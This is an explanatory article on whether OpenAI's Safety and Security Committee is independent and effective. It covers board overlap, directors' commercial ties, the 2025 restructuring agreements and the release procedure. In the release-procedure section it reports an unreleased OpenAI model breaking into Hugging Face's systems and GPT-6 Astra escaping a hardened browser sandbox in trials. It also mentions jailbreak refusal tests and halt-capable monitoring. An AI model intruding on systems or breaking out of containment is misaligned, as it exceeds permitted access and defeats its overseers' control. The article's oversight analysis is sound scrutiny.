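# Criticism of the OpenAI Safety and Security Committee's Independence and Effectiveness

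## What is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee?

The Safety and Security Committee is a small group of board members that oversees safety and security at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI's business, and it can hold back a new AI model until the company has dealt with safety concerns about it. Zico Kolter, who heads the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired it since September 2024.

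OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and added a commercial arm in 2019 to raise money for computing power. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge of both. The committee started in 2024 as an advisory group of that board, and its members included the chief executive and several employees. Changes in September 2024 and October 2025 gave it its present form.

### Formation and the 90-day review

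OpenAI's board set up the committee on 28 May 2024. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems far more capable than people under human control. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that the team's leaders, co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left that month, and that Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products." OpenAI had also just begun training its next flagship model.

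In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) put four directors at the head of the committee: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, and Sam Altman, the chief executive. (Morris wrote that Altman would lead the group, but OpenAI gave the chair to Taylor.) Five employees joined them:

- Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist
- Aleksander Madry, who ran preparedness, the work of testing models for dangerous capabilities
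- John Schulman, who led alignment science
- Lilian Weng, who led safety systems
- Matt Knight, who was in charge of security

Six of the nine members worked for the company they were overseeing, which drew early complaints about insiders. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general and former head of US Cyber Command, joined the board and the committee in June. Kolter followed in August, as Carnegie Mellon University announced in *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*.

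At this stage the committee could only advise. Its first task was to evaluate and further develop OpenAI's processes and safeguards within 90 days. It would then present its recommendations to the full board, and after the board reviewed them, OpenAI would publish an update on the ones it adopted. OpenAI said it would also retain outside specialists, including former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin.

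### The changes of September 2024

On 16 September 2024, OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that it was adopting the committee's recommendations, which covered five areas.

One of these, independent governance, changed the committee itself. Altman, Taylor and the five employees left, and the four remaining members were Kolter, who became chair; D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Nakasone; and Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

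The committee had previously only been able to make recommendations. Fortune (2024) reported that it also gained the power to supervise safety evaluations of new models and delay their launch. OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board," including "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed." The company did not say what would happen if the committee wanted a delay and the rest of the board did not.

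The remaining recommendations concerned the company's practices, and OpenAI set no dates for them. On security, it planned to restrict employees' access to information more tightly and to hire more people for round-the-clock security operations. It was also considering an industry body through which AI companies could share threat intelligence. On transparency, it promised to look for more ways to explain its safety work, beyond the system cards (reports on a model's capabilities and risks) it already published. It would seek more testing by outside organizations, and pointed to recent agreements with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies. It would also build a single safety framework with clearly defined criteria for launching a model, and the committee would approve it.

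By then the committee had already reviewed one launch, that of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It examined o1's safety test results and the criteria OpenAI used to judge whether the model was fit for release.

### The nonprofit and the company

Until October 2025, "the board" at OpenAI meant the nonprofit's board, which had authority over the whole organization. A restructuring that month left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business, now called OpenAI Group PBC, with a board each. The business, which builds and sells the models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The Foundation makes grants, owns a significant stake in the company and controls it, chiefly through the right to appoint and remove its directors. Taylor chairs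 both boards, and their memberships overlap heavily.

The committee belongs to the nonprofit but governs safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI, including OpenAI Group PBC," as the OpenAI Foundation put it in September 2026. Kolter has no seat on OpenAI Group PBC's board, but according to Fortune (2025), he can attend all of its meetings as an observer and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions.

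The September 2026 announcement was about a new member, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on evaluating advanced models for the US government. He too joined the nonprofit's board and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) described the committee's role as "overseeing risk management at OpenAI."

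State officials had a say in the restructuring because OpenAI's parent is a charity. Unlike an ordinary business, a charity has no shareholders who can sue if the directors misuse its assets, and the people it exists to benefit are usually too numerous and scattered to defend its purpose themselves. (OpenAI's stated beneficiary is all of humanity.) American law gives that job to state attorneys general, who can investigate a charity and sue to keep its assets devoted to its charitable purpose. Delaware's attorney general has authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it is incorporated there, and California's does because it operates and holds assets there.

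The offices of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, spent about a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plans. The reviews ended in October 2025 with a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and Bonta and a statement of no objection from Jennings. Among other conditions, the agreements require safety and security decisions to come before financial considerations. Fortune reported that Bonta and Kolter are the only people named in the California document. In Kolter's view, the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

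### How a release decision reaches the committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's written rules for releasing a model and for judging whether its safeguards against the model's dangerous capabilities are adequate. The policy covers only "severe harm," which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Under the policy, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

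Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and needs safeguards even during development.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company rated Critical, and the rating was for cybersecurity. The release is useful to follow because OpenAI wrote about it at several stages.

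OpenAI employees first run automated tests on every major model the company plans to release. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may be near a threshold. Staff can add slower and more expensive checks, such as attacks by human experts or trials by outside evaluators. Staff compile the automated test results in a Capabilities Report.

After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It described further tests in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During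 that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

Accounts differed that summer on who does this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

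The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members to one-year terms and appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

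If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, the framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in part of its training and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Its reasons were the evidence about Astra and an incident in which a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The large run restarted on 28 August under new security requirements.

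By 1 September, OpenAI had reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also added monitoring that can stop Astra mid-task, and initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether to release and whether to accept any remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation informs this decision but is not binding. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster," in the framework's term.

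Under the framework, the Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can review leadership's decisions and require reports and information from leadership. Where necessary, the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework does not require the committee to vote before a release.

OpenAI stated on 1 September that it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later it released the model with a summary of the safety work, *Safety overview* (2026). Neither post mentions the later steps in the written procedure, which involve the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive's decision and review by the committee.

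That procedure is due to change. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, and it still refers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of release decisions. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

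### Who supplies the information

The committee gets most of its information about a model through OpenAI's management. The table shows what each step relies on, according to the Preparedness Framework and OpenAI's September 2024 update.

| Step | What it relies on | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff evaluations | Direct tests of the model | Employees, plus outside evaluators where OpenAI decides a release warrants them |
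| Safety Advisory Group | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Employees, plus independent experts if the group chooses to ask them |
| Company leadership | The group's recommendation and reasons | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members leadership appoints |
| Committee | Briefings on safety evaluations, regular technical reports, reports on monitoring after release | Company leadership, plus regular contact with the safety and security teams |

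Under the framework, the committee can demand further reports from leadership. It also has regular contact with the safety and security teams, which lets members hear from people closer to the tests. Since the restructuring, Kolter has also been able to sit in on the company's board meetings and see the safety information the board receives. The information from both the teams and the board still originates inside OpenAI, and neither the 2024 update nor the framework gives the committee its own evaluators.

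## Is the committee independent of the company it oversees?

The committee's independence can mean independence from OpenAI's managers, from the board of OpenAI Group PBC, or from outside businesses that profit when OpenAI grows. No manager has sat on the committee since September 2024. But three of its five announced members also sit on the OpenAI Group PBC board, and one of those three runs a company that is a major OpenAI customer.

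### Managers on the committee

The earliest complaint was about the committee's membership. In May 2024, TechCrunch described its members as a who's who of company insiders, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*. TechCrunch also noted that OpenAI had named only two of the outside experts who would advise the committee and had not explained how much influence those experts would have. OpenAI did not immediately respond to IT Brew. In a July letter, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to bring independent experts into its governance, including the committee.

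Some criticism from that spring is about OpenAI in general. Leike made his remark about "shiny products" before the committee existed. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley published an article in The Economist on 26 May 2024, two days before OpenAI announced the committee. Both were among the directors who removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and both left the board when he returned. They argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves, because self-governance will not reliably withstand the pressure to make money, and that governments should regulate them instead. Their main example was OpenAI, whose nonprofit board was supposed to put the mission ahead of profit and, in their view, had been unable to.

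Toner and McCauley's argument would apply to any overseer inside the organization, whoever its members are, though they were not judging the committee's design. Taylor and Lawrence Summers, then also a director, replied in the same magazine that they had found Altman forthcoming, and that an outside law firm's review had rejected the idea that safety concerns made replacing him necessary.

Toner made a more specific allegation on a podcast on 28 May, the day OpenAI announced the committee. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that Altman had repeatedly given the earlier board "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes" at the company. If she is right, managers can mislead even independent directors, and the present committee also gets most of its information through management.

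In September 2024, OpenAI responded to the complaint about insiders by removing Altman, Taylor and the five employees from the committee, and began calling it an independent board oversight committee. Peters, writing in The Verge, was not fully convinced and put "independent" in quotation marks in the title *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Still, the change addressed the critics' original complaint, since none of the committee's announced members works for OpenAI, although Altman remains on the nonprofit's board.

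One committee member, D'Angelo, has gone against Altman before. He is the only director left from the board that removed Altman in 2023, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), though that board brought Altman back within days. The committee's other members all became directors after Altman's return.

### How far the two boards overlap

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also took a seat on the company's new board.

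Not For Private Gain (2026) has tracked the overlap since then. The group, which includes former employees, lawyers and advocates, wrote to the attorneys general in 2025 to oppose OpenAI's plans and now monitors whether OpenAI keeps the restructuring agreements. In early September 2026 it counted ten nonprofit directors, nine of whom also served on the company's board. Christiano's appointment on 9 September brought the number of nonprofit directors to eleven, with the overlap still at nine.

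| Date | Nonprofit directors | Of these, also on the company's board | Committee members | Of these, also on the company's board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| July 2026, after David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards | 10 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| September 2026, after Christiano joined | 11 | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The committee's figures are a little less certain than the boards'. They are based on the four members OpenAI named in September 2024: Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Fortune reported in November 2025 that all but Kolter also sat on the OpenAI board, and Inside Philanthropy still described D'Angelo and Nakasone as committee members in June 2026. The figures also depend on the assumption that Seligman has stayed and that neither Vélez nor Vince has joined.

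On those numbers, the share of committee members who are directors on both boards fell from three quarters to three fifths, which is still a majority. If the committee decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano cannot hold back a release unless at least one of those directors votes with them.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), one of the restructuring agreements, bars the committee's chair from sitting on the company's board but allows the other members to. It requires that only independent directors serve on the board's committees for audit and risk, executive pay, and nominations and governance, but it has no such rule for the Safety and Security Committee.

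The agreements did require that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says the nonprofit had to have at least two such directors, including the committee's chair. California's memorandum says that "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the chair would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

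California's wording, read literally, points to an existing director giving up a seat on the company's board. OpenAI seems to have understood it that way at first, since its *Our structure* described a second director who would "transition" to the nonprofit alone. OpenAI instead brought in Christiano, who was new to both boards. The practical difference is small, because moving an existing director would have left eight of ten directors on both boards, compared with nine of eleven now.

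OpenAI says it has the same people on both boards to make sure that the mission and commercial success "advance together" and "to avoid fragmented governance." These reasons have some merit, because a director who votes to delay a model as a member of the committee can then help carry out the delay at the company.

Directors can know what is going on at the company's board without having a seat on it. Kolter, for example, is an observer. Under the California memorandum, he can also observe the board's committees and see everything its directors regularly receive. He has no vote and owes no duties to the company's shareholders.

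### Two sets of duties

Directors have fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and loyalty on behalf of someone else. OpenAI's nonprofit directors owe theirs to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit.

Suppose a model is ready to sell, but the evidence that its safeguards work is incomplete. Waiting two months for better tests would cost the company revenue and might let a competitor get ahead. A director of the nonprofit should ask only whether the delay serves the mission. A director of an ordinary public benefit corporation would also have to consider the shareholders, so a person who held both positions would have conflicting obligations.

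The attorneys general addressed part of this problem. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, so both roles in the example above legally require the same thing. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which is critical of the restructuring overall, calls this rule "a critical foundational requirement."

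The rule covers only decisions that count as safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain regretted that it does not explicitly cover other decisions where the mission and the business might conflict, such as lobbying. Decisions about budgets or product schedules could create the same conflict. Directors who have spent months approving plans that depend on a launch may find it hard to set those plans aside when they review the launch's safety, even if the law requires them to.

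Overlap between the boards also weakens the nonprofit's main form of control, its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Nine of the eleven people who hold that power also sit on the company's board, so they would be using it on themselves or their colleagues. Not For Private Gain argued that if directors on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the power would be "effectively meaningless." The group did not accuse any director of this, but it worried that even well-informed directors acting in good faith would find it difficult to keep the two roles apart.

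Shareholders can put some pressure on these directors too. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a company director, though shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Kolter and Christiano have no seat on the company's board, but the other three committee members do, and investors who thought one of them too cautious could in principle vote that person off.

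Shareholders would find it hard to remove a director if the nonprofit objected. The nonprofit held 26% of the company at the restructuring, so if each share carries one vote, a removal it opposed would have needed about 90% of the remaining shares. A director who lost the vote would still have a seat on the nonprofit's board and could stay on the committee.

The agreements' other remedy is a required annual course for everyone who serves on both boards, covering the duties they owe in each role. The company's chief compliance officer teaches it with outside lawyers who specialize in corporate and nonprofit governance.

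A course like this can teach directors to recognize which role they are acting in and when to step out of a discussion, and it can make it harder for them to claim later that they didn't understand the rules. But it does not remove their conflicts of interest, because it does not change who is on the boards or what they stand to gain. An officer of the company that the directors are supposed to oversee also does part of the teaching.

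In September 2026, Not For Private Gain presumed that the training was happening, but noted that there was no public confirmation and that none would be expected. It asked OpenAI to describe how directors handle their two roles, including actual cases when the roles had conflicted, and to say whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.

### Commercial ties

A director who has no job at OpenAI can still make money from its success. The best-known collection of such financial ties is The OpenAI Files, which two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published in June 2025. It draws on legal complaints, media reports, open letters and social media posts (Nolan, 2025, *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). Much of the material was already public.

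The Files' complaint about conflicts of interest concerned OpenAI's board in general. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) refers to board members with "significant potential conflicts of interest" overseeing the decision to restructure, but does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. According to Filonov's summary, *The OpenAI Files*, the Files also pointed out that OpenAI had not announced that any director would stay out of that decision.

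Not For Private Gain published a more recent list of directors' ties in September 2026. The list cites The OpenAI Files for the ties of Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi, and adds Vélez and Vince, who joined the board a year after the Files came out. The table shows this list alongside the committee's announced membership.

| Director | On the committee? | Commercial tie listed |
|---|---|---|
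| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Chief executive of Quora, whose Poe chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Zico Kolter | Yes (chair) | None |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | Joined after the list appeared |
| Sam Altman | No | Investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
| Bret Taylor | No | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
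| Adebayo Ogunlesi | No | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| David Vélez | No | Leads Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | No | Leads the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | No | None |

Six of the ten directors on the list had ties, but only one of the four who were then on the committee. That makes the committee considerably less entangled than the board it belongs to, and critics who quote the figure for the whole board can give the wrong impression of it. (A blank entry only means that Not For Private Gain listed nothing.)

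D'Angelo is the exception. Poe sells access to AI models, so his company has an interest in when OpenAI releases new ones and on what terms. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades OpenAI on its promises to the attorneys general, adds that he owns shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the restructuring agreements. These ties give D'Angelo a personal stake in OpenAI's growth, but neither group cites a committee decision that the ties influenced.

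OpenAI declined to comment on the Files when they appeared, Field reports in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes every member of the nonprofit's board at the time as independent, except Altman.

The California memorandum requires a majority of the company's board to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides whether a director has such a relationship or interest. In 2025, Not For Private Gain expressed concern that the board would interpret this condition too narrowly, and asked the attorneys general to check its decisions.

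If only employment counts against independence, eight of OpenAI's nine directors are independent and the company easily passes the majority test. If the ties in the table also count, only three are independent (Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman), and a majority requires five. Two of those three are on the committee. The test does not apply to the committee itself, so OpenAI could add members with commercial ties without breaching it.

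The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the company, which replacing committee members would not remove. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it will receive significant additional shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain argued that the prospect of additional shares rewards speed and might bias the committee's decisions about releasing models. This incentive would affect Kolter and Christiano as much as anyone, since they help run the nonprofit. They would not personally receive the shares, though, and the rule that safety decisions must consider only the mission also applies to the committee.

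### Christiano's appointment

Christiano is the clearest case so far of OpenAI adding an outside critic to the committee. In his statement on joining, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion," and he wanted to contribute his expertise.

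He also wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results." He said he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership were taking the issue.

The OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate." He is a former OpenAI research leader, so he is not a complete outsider. He still advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is recusing himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

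The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the restructuring, accepted that Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second nonprofit-only director, but called it "the bare minimum" and said OpenAI had left it to the last minute. The appointment came seven weeks before the deadline. The report's publishers also suspected a public relations move, because the appointment came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices. Seven weeks before the appointment, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The publishers had already told Bonta in a May 2026 letter that the board's structure lacked sufficient safeguards for independent oversight.

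"Bare minimum" fairly describes the numbers, since the agreements called for two nonprofit-only directors, OpenAI has two, and the nine directors who sit on both boards have all kept their seats. It is a less fair description of the choice of Christiano. OpenAI could have met the requirement by taking an existing director off the company's board, which would have brought no new expertise to the committee. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain had asked for a new, independent director who knew about the nonprofit's safety responsibilities, and Christiano fits that description well.

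## Was the committee a sufficient safeguard in the 2025 restructuring?

The restructuring made the committee much more important, because the nonprofit gave up most of its other control over the business. The committee formally kept strong powers, including the authority to stop a release. Their extent is harder to judge because OpenAI has not published the two documents that define them.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

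In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business," while the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The committee belonged to the nonprofit's board, so the plan would have left it with no authority over the company's models.

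OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was money. It argued that its existing structure kept the board from directly considering investors' interests. It added in a court filing that some recent investors had insisted on a right to take their money back, with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure.

On 17 April 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025) published an open letter asking Bonta and Jennings to stop the plan. Ten former OpenAI employees signed it, as did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. So did several advocacy groups, including the Tech Oversight Project.

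The signatories started from OpenAI's legal purpose, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The signatories argued that no sale price could advance OpenAI's purpose as much as control of a leading AI company. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. They wanted the attorneys general to question OpenAI about its reasons and keep the nonprofit in charge. They also asked for a board with enough independence, expertise, staff and information to stand up to management.

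OpenAI changed course on 5 May and announced that the nonprofit would continue to control the business. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta in response to a petition against the conversion, saying that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations."

In a follow-up letter on 12 May, Not For Private Gain (2025) called the new plan a possible step in the right direction but warned that the nonprofit's "control" might mean little. Five people signed the letter: Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee; Tyler Whitmer and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology; Nathan Calvin of Encode AI; and Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA. They pointed out that directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance its mission against shareholders' interests, whoever appoints them. If the nonprofit fired a director for putting profit first, the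 replacement would have the same duty and might make the same choice.

They asked that the company's founding document make the mission its directors' first duty and that someone be able to enforce that duty. Enforcement could come through stronger powers for the nonprofit, including the power to fire directors and executives, or through a separate arrangement at least as strong as the attorneys general's existing oversight.

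Neither letter mentions the committee. The April signatories asked what safeguards would ensure that the systems OpenAI released were safe, but their complaint was about who would control the whole business. Not For Private Gain criticized the committee's powers later, after the attorneys general had made the committee part of the deal.

### The October 2025 terms

The final agreements fell between the old structure and the December plan. The table draws on the comparison Not For Private Gain published in November 2025.

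| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full management control | Only the powers of a minority shareholder | Approval right on safety and security, plus power to appoint and remove directors |
| Mission comes before profit | On all decisions | No | On safety and security decisions |
| AGI, once developed | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right by default | No special right |
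| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit's full control | Almost none over the business | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreements |

The May letter had called for the mission to come first in every decision. The attorneys general secured that priority only for decisions about safety and security, and the committee became the nonprofit's main way of applying it.

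The memorandum between the California Department of Justice (2025) and OpenAI contains three terms on the committee's power. The first requires safety and security decisions to consider only the mission. This rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation and expressly covers everything members do on the committee.

The second is the approval right. OpenAI's two entities must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization," over the company's actions on safety and security. (The recapitalization is the restructuring.)

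The third is the committee's authority to require mitigation measures, up to and including halting a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it. This matters because the Preparedness Framework covers few kinds of harm. For example, a model could stay below every threshold yet be unusually good at manipulating its users. The committee could hold that model back, and OpenAI's management could not object on the grounds that it had passed the company's own tests.

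An approval right requires OpenAI to wait for the committee to agree before a release, while a power to halt lets a release go ahead unless the committee steps in. The memorandum mentions both, but it ties the approval right to earlier practice, and the Preparedness Framework did not require a committee vote before each release. OpenAI could therefore argue that the committee may object to a release but that releases do not need its approval.

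### Undefined terms and unpublished documents

In its November statement, Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It considered the approval right the most important change. It also thought the committee's powers appeared broad but were poorly defined or defined in documents the public could not see.

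The agreements do not define "safety and security." The term clearly covers some matters, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but others are harder to classify. Not For Private Gain later asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which could be treated as a safety matter or an ordinary business deal. The California memorandum also addresses risks to teenagers in a separate paragraph that doesn't mention the committee, so it is unclear whether teen safety is part of the committee's work.

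Whitmer sees an advantage in the loose wording. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in November 2025, he said there was at least an argument that the committee decides its own remit. The mission-only rule gives this some support, since it covers all of the committee's decisions without listing subjects. An assertive committee could use that freedom to take on a great deal, but a timid one could leave difficult matters to the company without clearly breaking any rule.

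Whether the committee was a sufficient safeguard depends largely on a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted unanimously on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the committee's new role. The memorandum gives the committee the powers granted in that consent but quotes only one of them, "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the businesses it controls. The rest of the consent could grant wider powers or set conditions, such as a role for the full board.

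The contract containing the approval right is also unpublished. OpenAI had to give it and any material amendments to California's attorney general promptly, so state officials should know what it contains. Not For Private Gain asked for the consent in November 2025 and was still asking for it, and for the contract's wording, in September 2026.

There may be good reasons to keep parts of these documents private, such as details of OpenAI's security. It is harder to justify keeping the basic scope of the approval right secret, because the attorneys general presented that right as a protection for the public.

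### Training and internal use

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's internal testing, so the committee could not have prevented it by halting a release. The committee has authority over such cases only if its powers also cover how OpenAI trains models and uses them internally.

The California Department of Justice's memorandum is the best evidence that the committee's powers cover training and internal use. The committee's oversight extends to "model development and deployment," and its approval right applies to safety and security actions "as described above," which refers back to that phrase. Development must mean something more than deployment, and training a model is the most obvious part of it. Deployment can include internal use, since the Preparedness Framework applies to models that OpenAI deploys only internally.

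Other wording supports the opposite reading. The paragraph on mitigation measures mentions halting releases but not halting training. The phrase "up to and including" suggests that halting a release is the strongest measure available, and halting a major training run could be more drastic. The committee also oversees "processes and practices," so OpenAI could argue that the committee approves the general rules for training but not each run. If the committee did not approve individual runs before October 2025, the reference to "current practice" would support OpenAI's argument.

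On balance, the text supports some authority over training and internal use, because otherwise the word "development" would add almost nothing. But that authority rests mainly on the approval right, and therefore on the contract, which outsiders cannot read. The power to halt releases is much more explicit. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer for 80,000 Hours, also thought the committee could probably prevent training, but he described this as a guess.

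### The warrant

Not For Private Gain warned that the additional shares would bias the committee toward speed. Those shares would come from a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, in this case if the company's share price rises more than tenfold.

The target is ambitious. The company was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so a tenfold rise would bring it to $5 trillion, even if it issued no new shares. That would take growth of about 17% a year for 15 years.

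Not For Private Gain described the warrant's trigger as a tenfold rise in the share price within 15 years. According to OpenAI, the number of shares the nonprofit receives depends on the price when the warrant expires after 15 years, and increases the further that price is above the target. This weakens the objection, because delaying a model by two months in 2026 would probably make little difference to the share price in 2040, while a serious accident could do lasting damage. But a delay that caused OpenAI to lose its position in the market could still be expensive.

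The nonprofit already had a similar incentive under the old structure, which capped investors' profits and entitled the nonprofit to everything above the cap. It therefore stood to gain if OpenAI became enormously profitable. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit could receive under the warrant, so it is impossible to say how strong the new incentive is.

### A stock market listing

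On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing. The company had not decided on timing and said "it may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's control and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

The nonprofit's power over the company's board comes from a special class of shares called Class N. Under the California memorandum, the nonprofit's board decides whether to give up these shares. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval for certain changes, including some that would weaken the Class N rights. The nonprofit must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to a material reduction in those rights.

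The committee's approval right has less explicit protection. It comes from a contract between the nonprofit and the company, and the memorandum's list of changes that need 21 days' notice does not mention that contract. The nonprofit must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum period for that notice.

A stock market listing would not normally cancel an existing contract, and the memorandum stays in force unless OpenAI and the attorney general both agree in writing to end it. OpenAI therefore could not simply drop the committee's powers when it listed. But the contract could contain its own terms about a listing, which outsiders cannot check unless it is published. New shareholders might also press the company to release models faster, even if the committee's legal rights stayed the same.

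### Enforcement

The agreements give the attorneys general means of oversight beyond their general authority over charities. Under the California Department of Justice's memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Senior company staff must be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The attorney general can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major changes that require notice.

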